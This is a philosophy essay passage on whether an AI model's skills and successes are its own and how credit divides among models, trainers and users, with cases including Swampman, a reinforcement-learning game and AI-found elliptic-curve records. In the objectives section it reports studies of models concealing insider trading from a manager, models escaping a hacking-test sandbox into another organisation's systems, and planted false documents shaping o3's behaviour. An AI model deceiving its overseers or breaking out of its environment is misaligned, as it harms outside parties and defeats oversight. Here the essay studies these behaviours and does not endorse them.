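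A critic who wants to show that a network's competences are not its own therefore needs a new premise, such as that an ability given to you by someone else is not your own. This is much less plausible than the premise about compelled values. People don't choose their eyesight or their first language, and parents teach that language deliberately, but we still count both abilities as the person's own.

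Another person's control can still prevent a success from being apt, as when Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces his patient's movements for her. Similarly, if an engineer secretly watches a chatbot's conversations and types the hard answers herself, those answers manifest her knowledge. A trainer who finished work months ago isn't controlling the chatbot's answers in this way.

The case is harder when the trainer foresaw the exact question. Suppose she solves a mathematical problem and trains a model to recite her solution. When the model gives the right answer, the answer manifests the model's memory and the trainer's mathematical skill. The model has its own competence at reciting the solution, but not at solving the problem. The model's origin matters here only because it helps to show which competence the model has.

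### Swampman

On a present-state view of ownership, a competence belongs to whatever hosts it now, however it got there. On a historical view, the host must also have acquired it in the right way. Sosa's definition fits the present-state view better, because it concerns how reliably a performer would succeed if it tried and does not mention the past. He is also willing to count as competences abilities that come with our brains.

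Donald Davidson devised an extreme test of views like this. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroying Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and behaves as Davidson would have. Davidson denied that Swampman would mean anything by the sounds he made, because Swampman had never learned any words.

If Davidson could ride a bicycle, then on a present-state view Swampman can too. This seems right, because he would reliably stay upright by making the same small adjustments. He has the skill by luck, but aptness only rules out succeeding by luck, and that isn't how he stays upright.

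It is less clear whether Swampman has other abilities. He would greet Davidson's friends by name, but it is odd to say that he recognises people he has never met. If functions depend on history, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, since he has no ancestors. History may therefore matter to whether something has an aim, even if it doesn't affect how reliably the thing would achieve one. Similarly, if a computer's faulty disk happened to fill with exactly the weights of a trained translation network, the computer would translate French as well as the original, but on a historical account of functions, translating would not be its function.

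Buhr and colleagues use Swampman to raise another problem for Sosa, who must explain how Swampman, or anyone else, could acquire a first piece of knowledge. The problem seems worst for reflective knowledge, because someone with no past has no record by which to judge his own reliability. It is less severe for a newly trained model than for Swampman, because training can shape the model's confidence as well as its answers.

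### Räz's invasion game

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends a historical view that is more favourable to machines than Hakli and Mäkelä's. He holds that agents need control over what they do, that this control requires the mechanism behind their behaviour to be their own, and that they make the mechanism their own by learning. He illustrates this with a program simple enough for us to follow everything it learns.

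In the invasion game, an attacker moves one place to the left or right along a line, and the program has to make the same move to block him. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow, but the program starts with no information about what the arrows mean. It has a connection from each arrow to each move, so four in all, and each connection has a weight *h* that starts at 1. The probability of a move is its share of the total weight for the arrow shown:

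*p*(right | →) = *h*(→, right) / [*h*(→, right) + *h*(→, left)]

This is one half at the start. After each round, the program updates every weight:

*h*(new) = *h*(old) − *γ*(*h*(old) − 1) + *λ*

The reward *λ* is 1 for the connection it has just used if the move blocked the attacker, and 0 if the move did not. For all other connections, *λ* is 0. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, controls forgetting, which moves each weight back towards 1.

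Suppose there is no forgetting (*γ* is 0) and a right arrow means the attacker will go right. The first time the program happens to respond to a right arrow by moving right, the weight of that connection rises to 2, and the probability of making the same move at the next right arrow rises to two-thirds. After eight such successes, the weight is 9 and the probability is nine-tenths.

| Part of the game | What sets it |
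|---|---|
| The possible arrows and moves, and the connections between them | The designers |
| The starting weights, the update rule and *γ* | The designers |
| The program's first moves | Chance, with odds set by the designers |
| Which move blocks the attacker after each arrow | The attacker's behaviour |
| The weights after many rounds | The update rule and the program's experience |

Räz does not count the program's first moves as actions, because the designers and chance account for them completely. He considers the later moves actions in a very rudimentary sense, because they depend on what has worked for the program. He denies that a program with the correct connections built in is even a candidate for agency, although it would play perfectly from the start.

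The two programs behave differently if the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows. In one simulation that Räz describes, this happens after 250 rounds, and a trained program's success rate falls from over 90% to under 10% before recovering. The program with built-in connections would go from always succeeding to always failing, and would not recover.

Forgetting helps the learner recover, but it also limits how often the learner can succeed. If *γ* is 0.1, no weight can rise above 11, because at that point forgetting removes as much weight each round as a success adds. The success rate therefore can't exceed 11/12, or about 92%. But once the old move stops working, its weight falls from 11 to about 2.2 in 20 rounds. Without forgetting, the weight would stay at 11, and the new move would need ten successes to catch up.

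Räz also considers a program that tries a move for each arrow, keeps the move if it works and switches if it doesn't. This program would handle the reversal, and its behaviour depends on its past. Räz still denies that it learns in the right way, because its designers specified its response to every possible history.

This distinction is unconvincing because the designers of the learning program also decided how every possible history would change its probabilities, and neither program starts with any information about what the arrows mean. It seems better to say that programs differ in how much of their final behaviour comes from experience and how much their designers supplied in advance.

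In harder tasks, experience has to supply much more. In another of Räz's examples, a program has to find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. It takes several hundred steps on average at first but eventually only about 15, and the shortest route takes 14. Designers could store the route through one maze, but a ten-by-ten grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of walls, more than 10³⁰, so nobody could store a route for each. Similarly, the developers of language models could never have written out answers to everything people ask.

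Copying raises the same problem for Räz's view as it did for the view that skill takes practice. Räz could say that a copy of the trained program inherits ownership of its mechanism from the program that did the learning, or that the copy doesn't own its mechanism. If the copy doesn't, neither does nearly any language model in use, since companies serve users with copies. The present-state view seems better for judging whether a block is apt, because the same competence explains why both programs succeed. Räz's contrast is still useful for finding out how much of a competence the designers must already have had.

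### Truetemp and fine-tuning

The present-state view may be too broad, because an ability can be inside someone without seeming to be theirs. Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a device in his head that measures the temperature and causes him to believe the correct reading. Truetemp doesn't know why he has these beliefs, but they are always right. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature.

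In Sosa's terms, Truetemp resembles the man who thinks he is guessing at an eye chart, since both are reliable without realising it. But the man reads the chart with his own eyes, while Truetemp's implanted device seems to be a foreign object. Being implanted by a surgeon can't be enough to make it foreign, because surgeons also fit cochlear implants, and people learn to hear with those.

John Greco and others have suggested that an ability must be integrated with the rest of a person's mind. She should be able to correct it using her other beliefs, and to use its results when she thinks about other things. Truetemp might achieve this in time. He could notice that his hunches match the thermometer, start to dress by them and learn to distrust them when he has a fever. Integration usually takes time, but the requirement concerns how the person's mind works now, so it is compatible with a present-state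 view.

The same question arises about fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Suppose they fine-tune a general-purpose model on vibration readings from factory machines until it reliably identifies when a bearing needs replacing. A tester could tell it that an engineer fitted a new bearing this morning, or that the sensor is broken, and see whether its answer changes. She could also ask it to plan next week's maintenance and check whether the plan reflects its diagnoses.

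If the model fails all of these tests, its new behaviour is like Truetemp's device. The weights would still contain a narrow competence at classifying vibration readings, and a correct diagnosis could manifest it. But it would be misleading to credit the model as a whole with a competence at maintaining machinery. If a little more training could remove the behaviour without affecting anything else, that would be another sign of poor integration.

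Behaviour that developers add in this way can become integrated with the rest of a model's behaviour. For example, the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used affected both how versions of o3 wrote code and whether they kept their promises. The information was false, so it gave the models no knowledge, but it was far better integrated than Truetemp's hunches. Experiments are therefore needed in each case to determine whether fine-tuning produces an isolated habit or something the whole model can use.

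### Whose character and whose objective?

Anthropic, which trains the model Claude, hopes that this training will be compatible with Claude's choices being its own. It states this as a hope rather than a finding, near the end of the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic reasons that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's actions can at least be a coherent expression of who Claude is, and one that Claude endorses.

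Coherence and endorsement are conditions on an agent's present state. The obvious objection is that Beth meets them too, since she endorses her new values and they fit together as well as Ann's do. Anthropic accepts that Claude's agreement with the constitution is not strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the document influences that agreement. For the same reason, Claude's agreement can't show that its character is its own in the sense a historical theory requires.

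Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, looked for experimental evidence of where a model's objectives come from. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each played Alpha, an automated trader that receives an illegal tip about a merger, trades on it, and is then asked whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before the software picked one.

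Both models favoured concealment more when Amy, the manager receiving the report, did not already know about the tip. The difference averaged 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, though it was far smaller when the question was framed negatively. So the models were sensitive to whether a lie could mislead someone.

Shkolnikov then compared two prompts. One gave Alpha a motive to conceal the tip, since admitting it would cost the firm its gains. The other added an explicit tactic, attributing the trade to public analysis. This increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so supplying a motive was not equivalent to supplying the tactic.

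A more exploratory comparison suggested that the models weren't simply pursuing Alpha's goal either. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made the models slightly more inclined to conceal the tip even when concealing it would lose money. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the tests could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own, because it could have come from the prompt or the training data.

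An objective that comes from the prompt, however, disappears when the prompt changes, as an actor drops a character's ambitions after the play. One that comes from training may persist through every role the model plays, and on a present-state view it could then be the model's own, whoever caused it.

If training always counts as an outside source, no test could show that a language model has an objective of its own, since the model's behaviour depends entirely on its training, its input and chance. Shkolnikov suggests that ownership may require learning through interaction with the physical world, which is close to Räz's view. But people also get many of their objectives from evolution and upbringing, so this standard needs a further argument.

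Experiments could still address the question about the model's present state. Researchers could vary the role and the instructions, or remove the software that keeps calling the model, and see whether the objective persists. Shkolnikov warns that if the model kept producing text without that software, this alone would prove little, because a model with no objective also does so until it generates a token that ends its output.

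We can often identify a competence without settling whose objective it served. In an incident Shkolnikov discusses, models taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. The prompt had set their task, and the surrounding software kept them working on it. Shkolnikov regards the incident as strong evidence of what the models can do, but not of malicious aims. Similarly, a locksmith who opens a safe on someone else's orders still uses her own skill.

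## How credit divides between a system, its trainers and its users

A locksmith who opens a safe deserves credit for opening it, whatever we think of the person who sent her. On Sosa's account, a performer earns this kind of credit when its success manifests its competence, and the performer need not be a person. If a knife slices a tomato cleanly because it is sharp, the knife earns some credit, even though the cook chose the aim. If the cook instead uses her strength to force a blunt knife through the tomato, she gets the credit.

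Credit requires much less than praise. People earn praise by making an effort, giving something up or acting from a good motive, and a knife does none of these things. Ward (2023), in *Extending Credit*, calls a success creditworthy when it is not too accidental to be eligible for praise. A performer can meet that condition without effort, sacrifice or a good motive. Ward also holds that a performer can sometimes earn credit without being aware that what it is doing will succeed. If that is right, the model that expected to settle about 54 open conjectures but settled nine can still earn credit for the nine.

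Someone can also earn credit for one thing she did and not for another that she did at the same time. In Ward's example, a person who does something courageous in order to become famous deserves no credit for the courageous act. If she pulled a child out of a river, she may still deserve credit for the swimming.

### One proof, several successes

Davidson pointed out that a single action can fit several descriptions. A man who flips a switch also turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. A network's output can likewise be a correct proof, a sign that a new training method works, and the answer to a user's question.

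When a network answers a user's question with a correct proof, the proof may manifest the network's mathematical skill, provided that the network worked it out rather than remembered it. Giving the network that skill was a further success, which manifests its trainers' engineering skill. If the question was good, asking it may manifest the user's skill at choosing problems.

Even if a system's proof manifests the system's mathematical skill, and that skill manifests the skill of its trainers, it doesn't follow that the proof manifests any mathematical skill in the trainers. Prop makers cast bottles out of sugar so that actors can break them safely. When a bottle shatters, the shattering manifests its fragility, and its fragility manifests the prop maker's skill, but the shattering doesn't manifest any fragility in the prop maker.

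### Does the trainers' credit reduce the network's?

Crediting a system for a result need not reduce the credit due to its trainers or users, because there is no fixed amount of credit to share. Suppose a result needs both a mathematician's idea and a computer search. If either were missing, we would lose the whole result. If we measure each contribution by how much we would lose without it, each is 100%, and the total is 200%.

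Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 that brings such totals back to 100%. It gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Here, each adds nothing when it joins first and everything when it joins second, so each gets half. The rule is a reasonable way to split a cash prize, but a poor measure of whose competence a result manifests. If the work had needed three more parties, all essential, the mathematician's share would have dropped to a fifth, though her idea would have been just as good.

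People don't treat credit as a fixed amount that teachers and pupils must divide. When a pupil wins a piano competition, her teacher can take credit for how well she has learned to play without reducing her credit for how she played. The teacher's help would reduce the pupil's credit if it replaced her skill during the performance, for example if the judges heard a recording of the teacher.

A piano teacher is an imperfect comparison for a network's trainers, because the teacher can usually play the piano, while people who train a model to do mathematics often couldn't have found its proofs. This supports crediting the network, since the trainers can't claim credit for exercising a skill they lack. But a piano pupil gives up her Saturday mornings to practise, and a network gives up nothing that we know of, which counts against praising it.

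Teachers also vary in how much they contribute. A coach who accepts only national champions can take less credit for their medals than one who starts with beginners. If Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had, the team that did the reinforcement learning resembles the first coach. More of the credit then goes to whoever did the pretraining, and some to the people who wrote the training text.

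The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a June 2026 statement endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, complains that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. If a model's proof depends on a trick it absorbed from someone's paper, that step manifests the model's memory and that person's ingenuity.

### The visitor in Chicago

Users usually contribute less than trainers do, and many only ask a question and believe the answer. Jennifer Lackey discussed a similar case in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). A visitor arriving at a railway station in Chicago asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who knows the city extremely well, tells him that it is two blocks east. He believes her and now knows where the tower is.

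Lackey objects that the visitor seems to deserve hardly any credit for being right, since his belief is true because the stranger knows Chicago. The visitor obviously knows where the tower is, but he wouldn't if knowledge were true belief for which the believer deserves credit.

John Greco replies in *Achieving Knowledge* (2010) that someone can deserve credit for a joint success without having contributed the most. A footballer who taps in a brilliant pass deserves credit for the goal, even though the pass was the hard part. He would deserve none if he had been looking the other way and the ball had bounced in off his head. The visitor is like the attentive player. He asked an adult rather than a toddler, understood what she told him, and would have been suspicious if she had said that the tower was in Wisconsin.

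Lackey thinks this sort of reply faces a dilemma. If credit requires a large contribution, the visitor doesn't get credit. If a small contribution is enough, people who lack knowledge will get credit too. Suppose the stranger means to mislead the visitor but has confused east with west, so her lie turns out to be true. The visitor has been as careful and contributed as much as before, but he doesn't know where the tower is.

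Sosa has an answer to the second half of the dilemma, because in his theory the size of the contribution matters less than how the success came about. When the stranger is honest, the truth of the visitor's belief manifests her knowledge of the city, together with his ability to recognise a sensible informant. When she is a confused liar, his belief is true because her mistake cancelled her lie. The drawback of this answer is that some of the competence behind the visitor's knowledge is somebody else's. Greco later accepted something similar in *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020), where he treats passing on knowledge as a joint achievement of the speaker and the hearer.

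A person who asks a language model for directions is worse placed than the visitor in one respect, because a model may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, while a stranger who doesn't know the way usually hesitates. Much therefore depends on what the user does with the answer.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on some subject. A user who believes all its answers will also be right 80% of the time, and her own competence explains almost none of that success. Another user, who knows the subject a little, recognises three-quarters of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Out of 100 answers she accepts 85, of which 80 are true, so 94% of the beliefs she forms are true. The model's competence explains why there were 80 right answers to accept, and her own explains why she accepted only five of the 20 wrong ones.

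Overall accuracy figures may not show who contributed what. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, cites a randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which an AI second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%. The doctors in the AI group would presumably have made many of their correct diagnoses anyway, and these could manifest their own competence as fully as before. In other cases the AI changed a doctor's mind for the better. It may also have talked a few doctors out of a correct diagnosis, in which case it corrected more than seven mistakes per hundred diagnoses.

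### The achievement gap

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful and that automation threatens it. On their account, the size of an achievement depends on the value of what the person produces, how she contributed to it, how much effort and sacrifice her commitment took and whether she made that commitment voluntarily. When a machine takes over the difficult part, the product may be as good as ever, but the person has contributed less and worked less hard for it. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap, the counterpart of the more familiar responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

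A translator who used to translate novels now checks a machine's drafts. In a chapter of 400 sentences, she changes 12. Those changes manifest her skill at translating. Leaving the other 388 sentences alone can also manifest a skill, at judging translations rather than writing them, if she read them carefully and would have noticed anything wrong. If she approved them without reading them, their quality doesn't manifest any skill of hers.

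One could reply that automation only moves achievement to another part of the work. Photographers don't draw, but some photographs are great achievements because choosing the moment and the light is difficult. This reply is good where automation leaves people something difficult to do, but it is less comforting for the translator if the drafts keep improving until her checking makes no difference.

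Giving the system credit for the 388 sentences doesn't close the gap either, since the gap Danaher and Nyholm describe is something missing from the translator's working life. The system's trainers may have achieved a great deal, but they are far fewer than the translators who lost part of their work.

### A record for elliptic curves

An unusually well-documented case comes from number theory. An elliptic curve is given by an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, leaving aside a few degenerate ones. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, (3, 5) is a rational point on *y*² = *x*³ − 2, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), another rational point. Every rational point on this curve comes from (3, 5) by drawing lines and reflecting, so the curve has rank 1. A curve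 of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether the rank of an elliptic curve has an upper limit.

In 2006 Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found a curve of rank at least 28 by constructing a surface and slicing it in a way that yields curves of high rank. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced a curve of rank at least 30 and then one of at least 31 in August 2026. On 17 October the mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had reached 32. That rank is exact if two standard conjectures hold.

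There is no doubt that these searches succeeded. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, the entry for Howell's rank-31 curve, lists 31 independent points, and a computer can check that they lie on the curve and that none of them can be built from the others. But the points don't reveal how anyone found them. For that we need the history of the search:

| Contributor | Competence | What it helps to explain |
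|---|---|---|
| Elkies | Constructing the surface and working out how to slice it | Why searches could reach such high ranks |
| Claude, Anthropic's model | Finding record curves in response to a short request | Why ranks 30 and 31 came within days of each other |
| Claude's developers | Training a model that can do this | Why there was such a model to ask |
| Alpöge and Howell | Knowing the field, choosing the problem and recognising a record | Why Claude worked on these curves, and why anyone heard about it |
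| Li | Finding several other suitable surfaces | Why later searches had more places to look |
| Li, Klagsbrun and Elkies, and a team in Sydney | Running large AI-assisted searches | How the three known curves of rank at least 32 came to light |

How much credit Claude deserves depends on how much of the method its users supplied in the prompt. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell both know the field well, but used a relatively simple prompt and a version of Claude that Anthropic has not released. If the prompt did not explain how to find the curve, Claude must have supplied most of the method. It presumably knew Elkies's technique from published work, so this part of its success manifested memory. Choosing where to search and writing programs fast enough to do it would take more than memory.

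Such a search can depend on luck and still show competence. Li estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, of which only three are known to have rank at least 32. No searcher could have predicted which ones. But a fisherman who knows where the fish are and casts all day deserves credit for his catch, even though he couldn't have predicted which cast would succeed.

Who deserves the most credit depends on what we want to explain. We would mention Claude to explain why the record rose in August 2026, after two years at 29, and Elkies to explain why record-breakers search these curves and not others. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb made both points when he told Quanta Magazine that AI is "now a real participant in the search" but that a human built the geometric object behind the records two decades ago.

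Nobody in the table earns credit for settling whether ranks have a limit. Blair Butler, one of the Sydney team, thinks that would take a new idea. After August, his colleague Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week from someone advertising an unpublished general method. None appeared, which he took as evidence that no such method exists yet.

### Who signs the paper?

According to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, which Quanta Magazine published in November 2026, OpenAI signs mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration reserves authorship for human beings. The Next Web reports that the declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose all their use of AI and to remain personally responsible for the correctness of their results.

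The signatories' reason is that authors both take credit for a discovery and answer for its correctness. A language model can take credit for a proof, in Sosa's sense, if the proof manifests its skill. It can't answer for the proof's correctness the way a mathematician does, by replying to a referee two years later or by losing her reputation over a mistake.

Each convention therefore leaves something out. Under Anthropic's, readers learn which system found the proof but not who will correct it. When a proof carries a company's name, readers know who can answer for it but can't tell whether the company's model or its mathematicians did the mathematics. Under the Leiden rule, a person who typed one sentence and checked the result might appear as the sole author of a proof she could not have found. The disclosure requirement fixes much of this if people read the disclosures.

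Bjerre defends an idea close to the Leiden rule for books. The Danish entrepreneur Martin Thorborg used AI in writing his autobiography, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, concluded that he had not written it himself. Bjerre argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text, rather than its sole origin. This describes one of an author's jobs well. But readers who admire Thorborg's prose will want to know whose skill it manifests, and they can't learn that from his willingness to answer for it.

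Film-makers dealt with a similar problem by crediting the director, the composer and the stunt performers separately. Mathematicians have begun to do something similar in their acknowledgements. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

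### Blame and property

People seem more willing to blame someone for a machine's failures than to credit her for its successes. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that this can be fair. Someone who publishes a model's work without checking it deserves blame for her carelessness if it contains a blunder, but she deserves less credit for publishing its excellent essay than if she had written it herself.

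Stonehouse and Friedman (2026) found a related asymmetry in judgements about ownership. Their paper, *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*), reports seven experiments with 2,499 participants. In one experiment, participants read about Eliza, a biologist who assembles a living creature called Krugon from parts of dead bodies. Krugon comes across a dog in a pond. In one version he drowns it, and in the other he saves it from drowning. Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owns Krugon when he drowned the dog than when he saved it.

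Stonehouse and Friedman suggest that people sometimes call a thing someone's property to mark that person as responsible for it. Harm did not always affect judgments of ownership, however. When the story mentioned that Eliza had hoped Krugon would be peaceful, participants attributed ownership about equally whether he did harm or good. A supplementary experiment with robots also found no effect of harm, so the result may not extend to neural networks.

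These judgements concern property, not skill. In the final experiment, a circus captures Krugon and makes large profits by exhibiting him. When Krugon was kind, participants were more willing to give Eliza a share but less inclined to say that she owned him. Even if it had been clear who owned Krugon, participants could not have inferred from this whose competence saved the dog, just as a racehorse's owner collects the prize money although the speed that won the race is the horse's.
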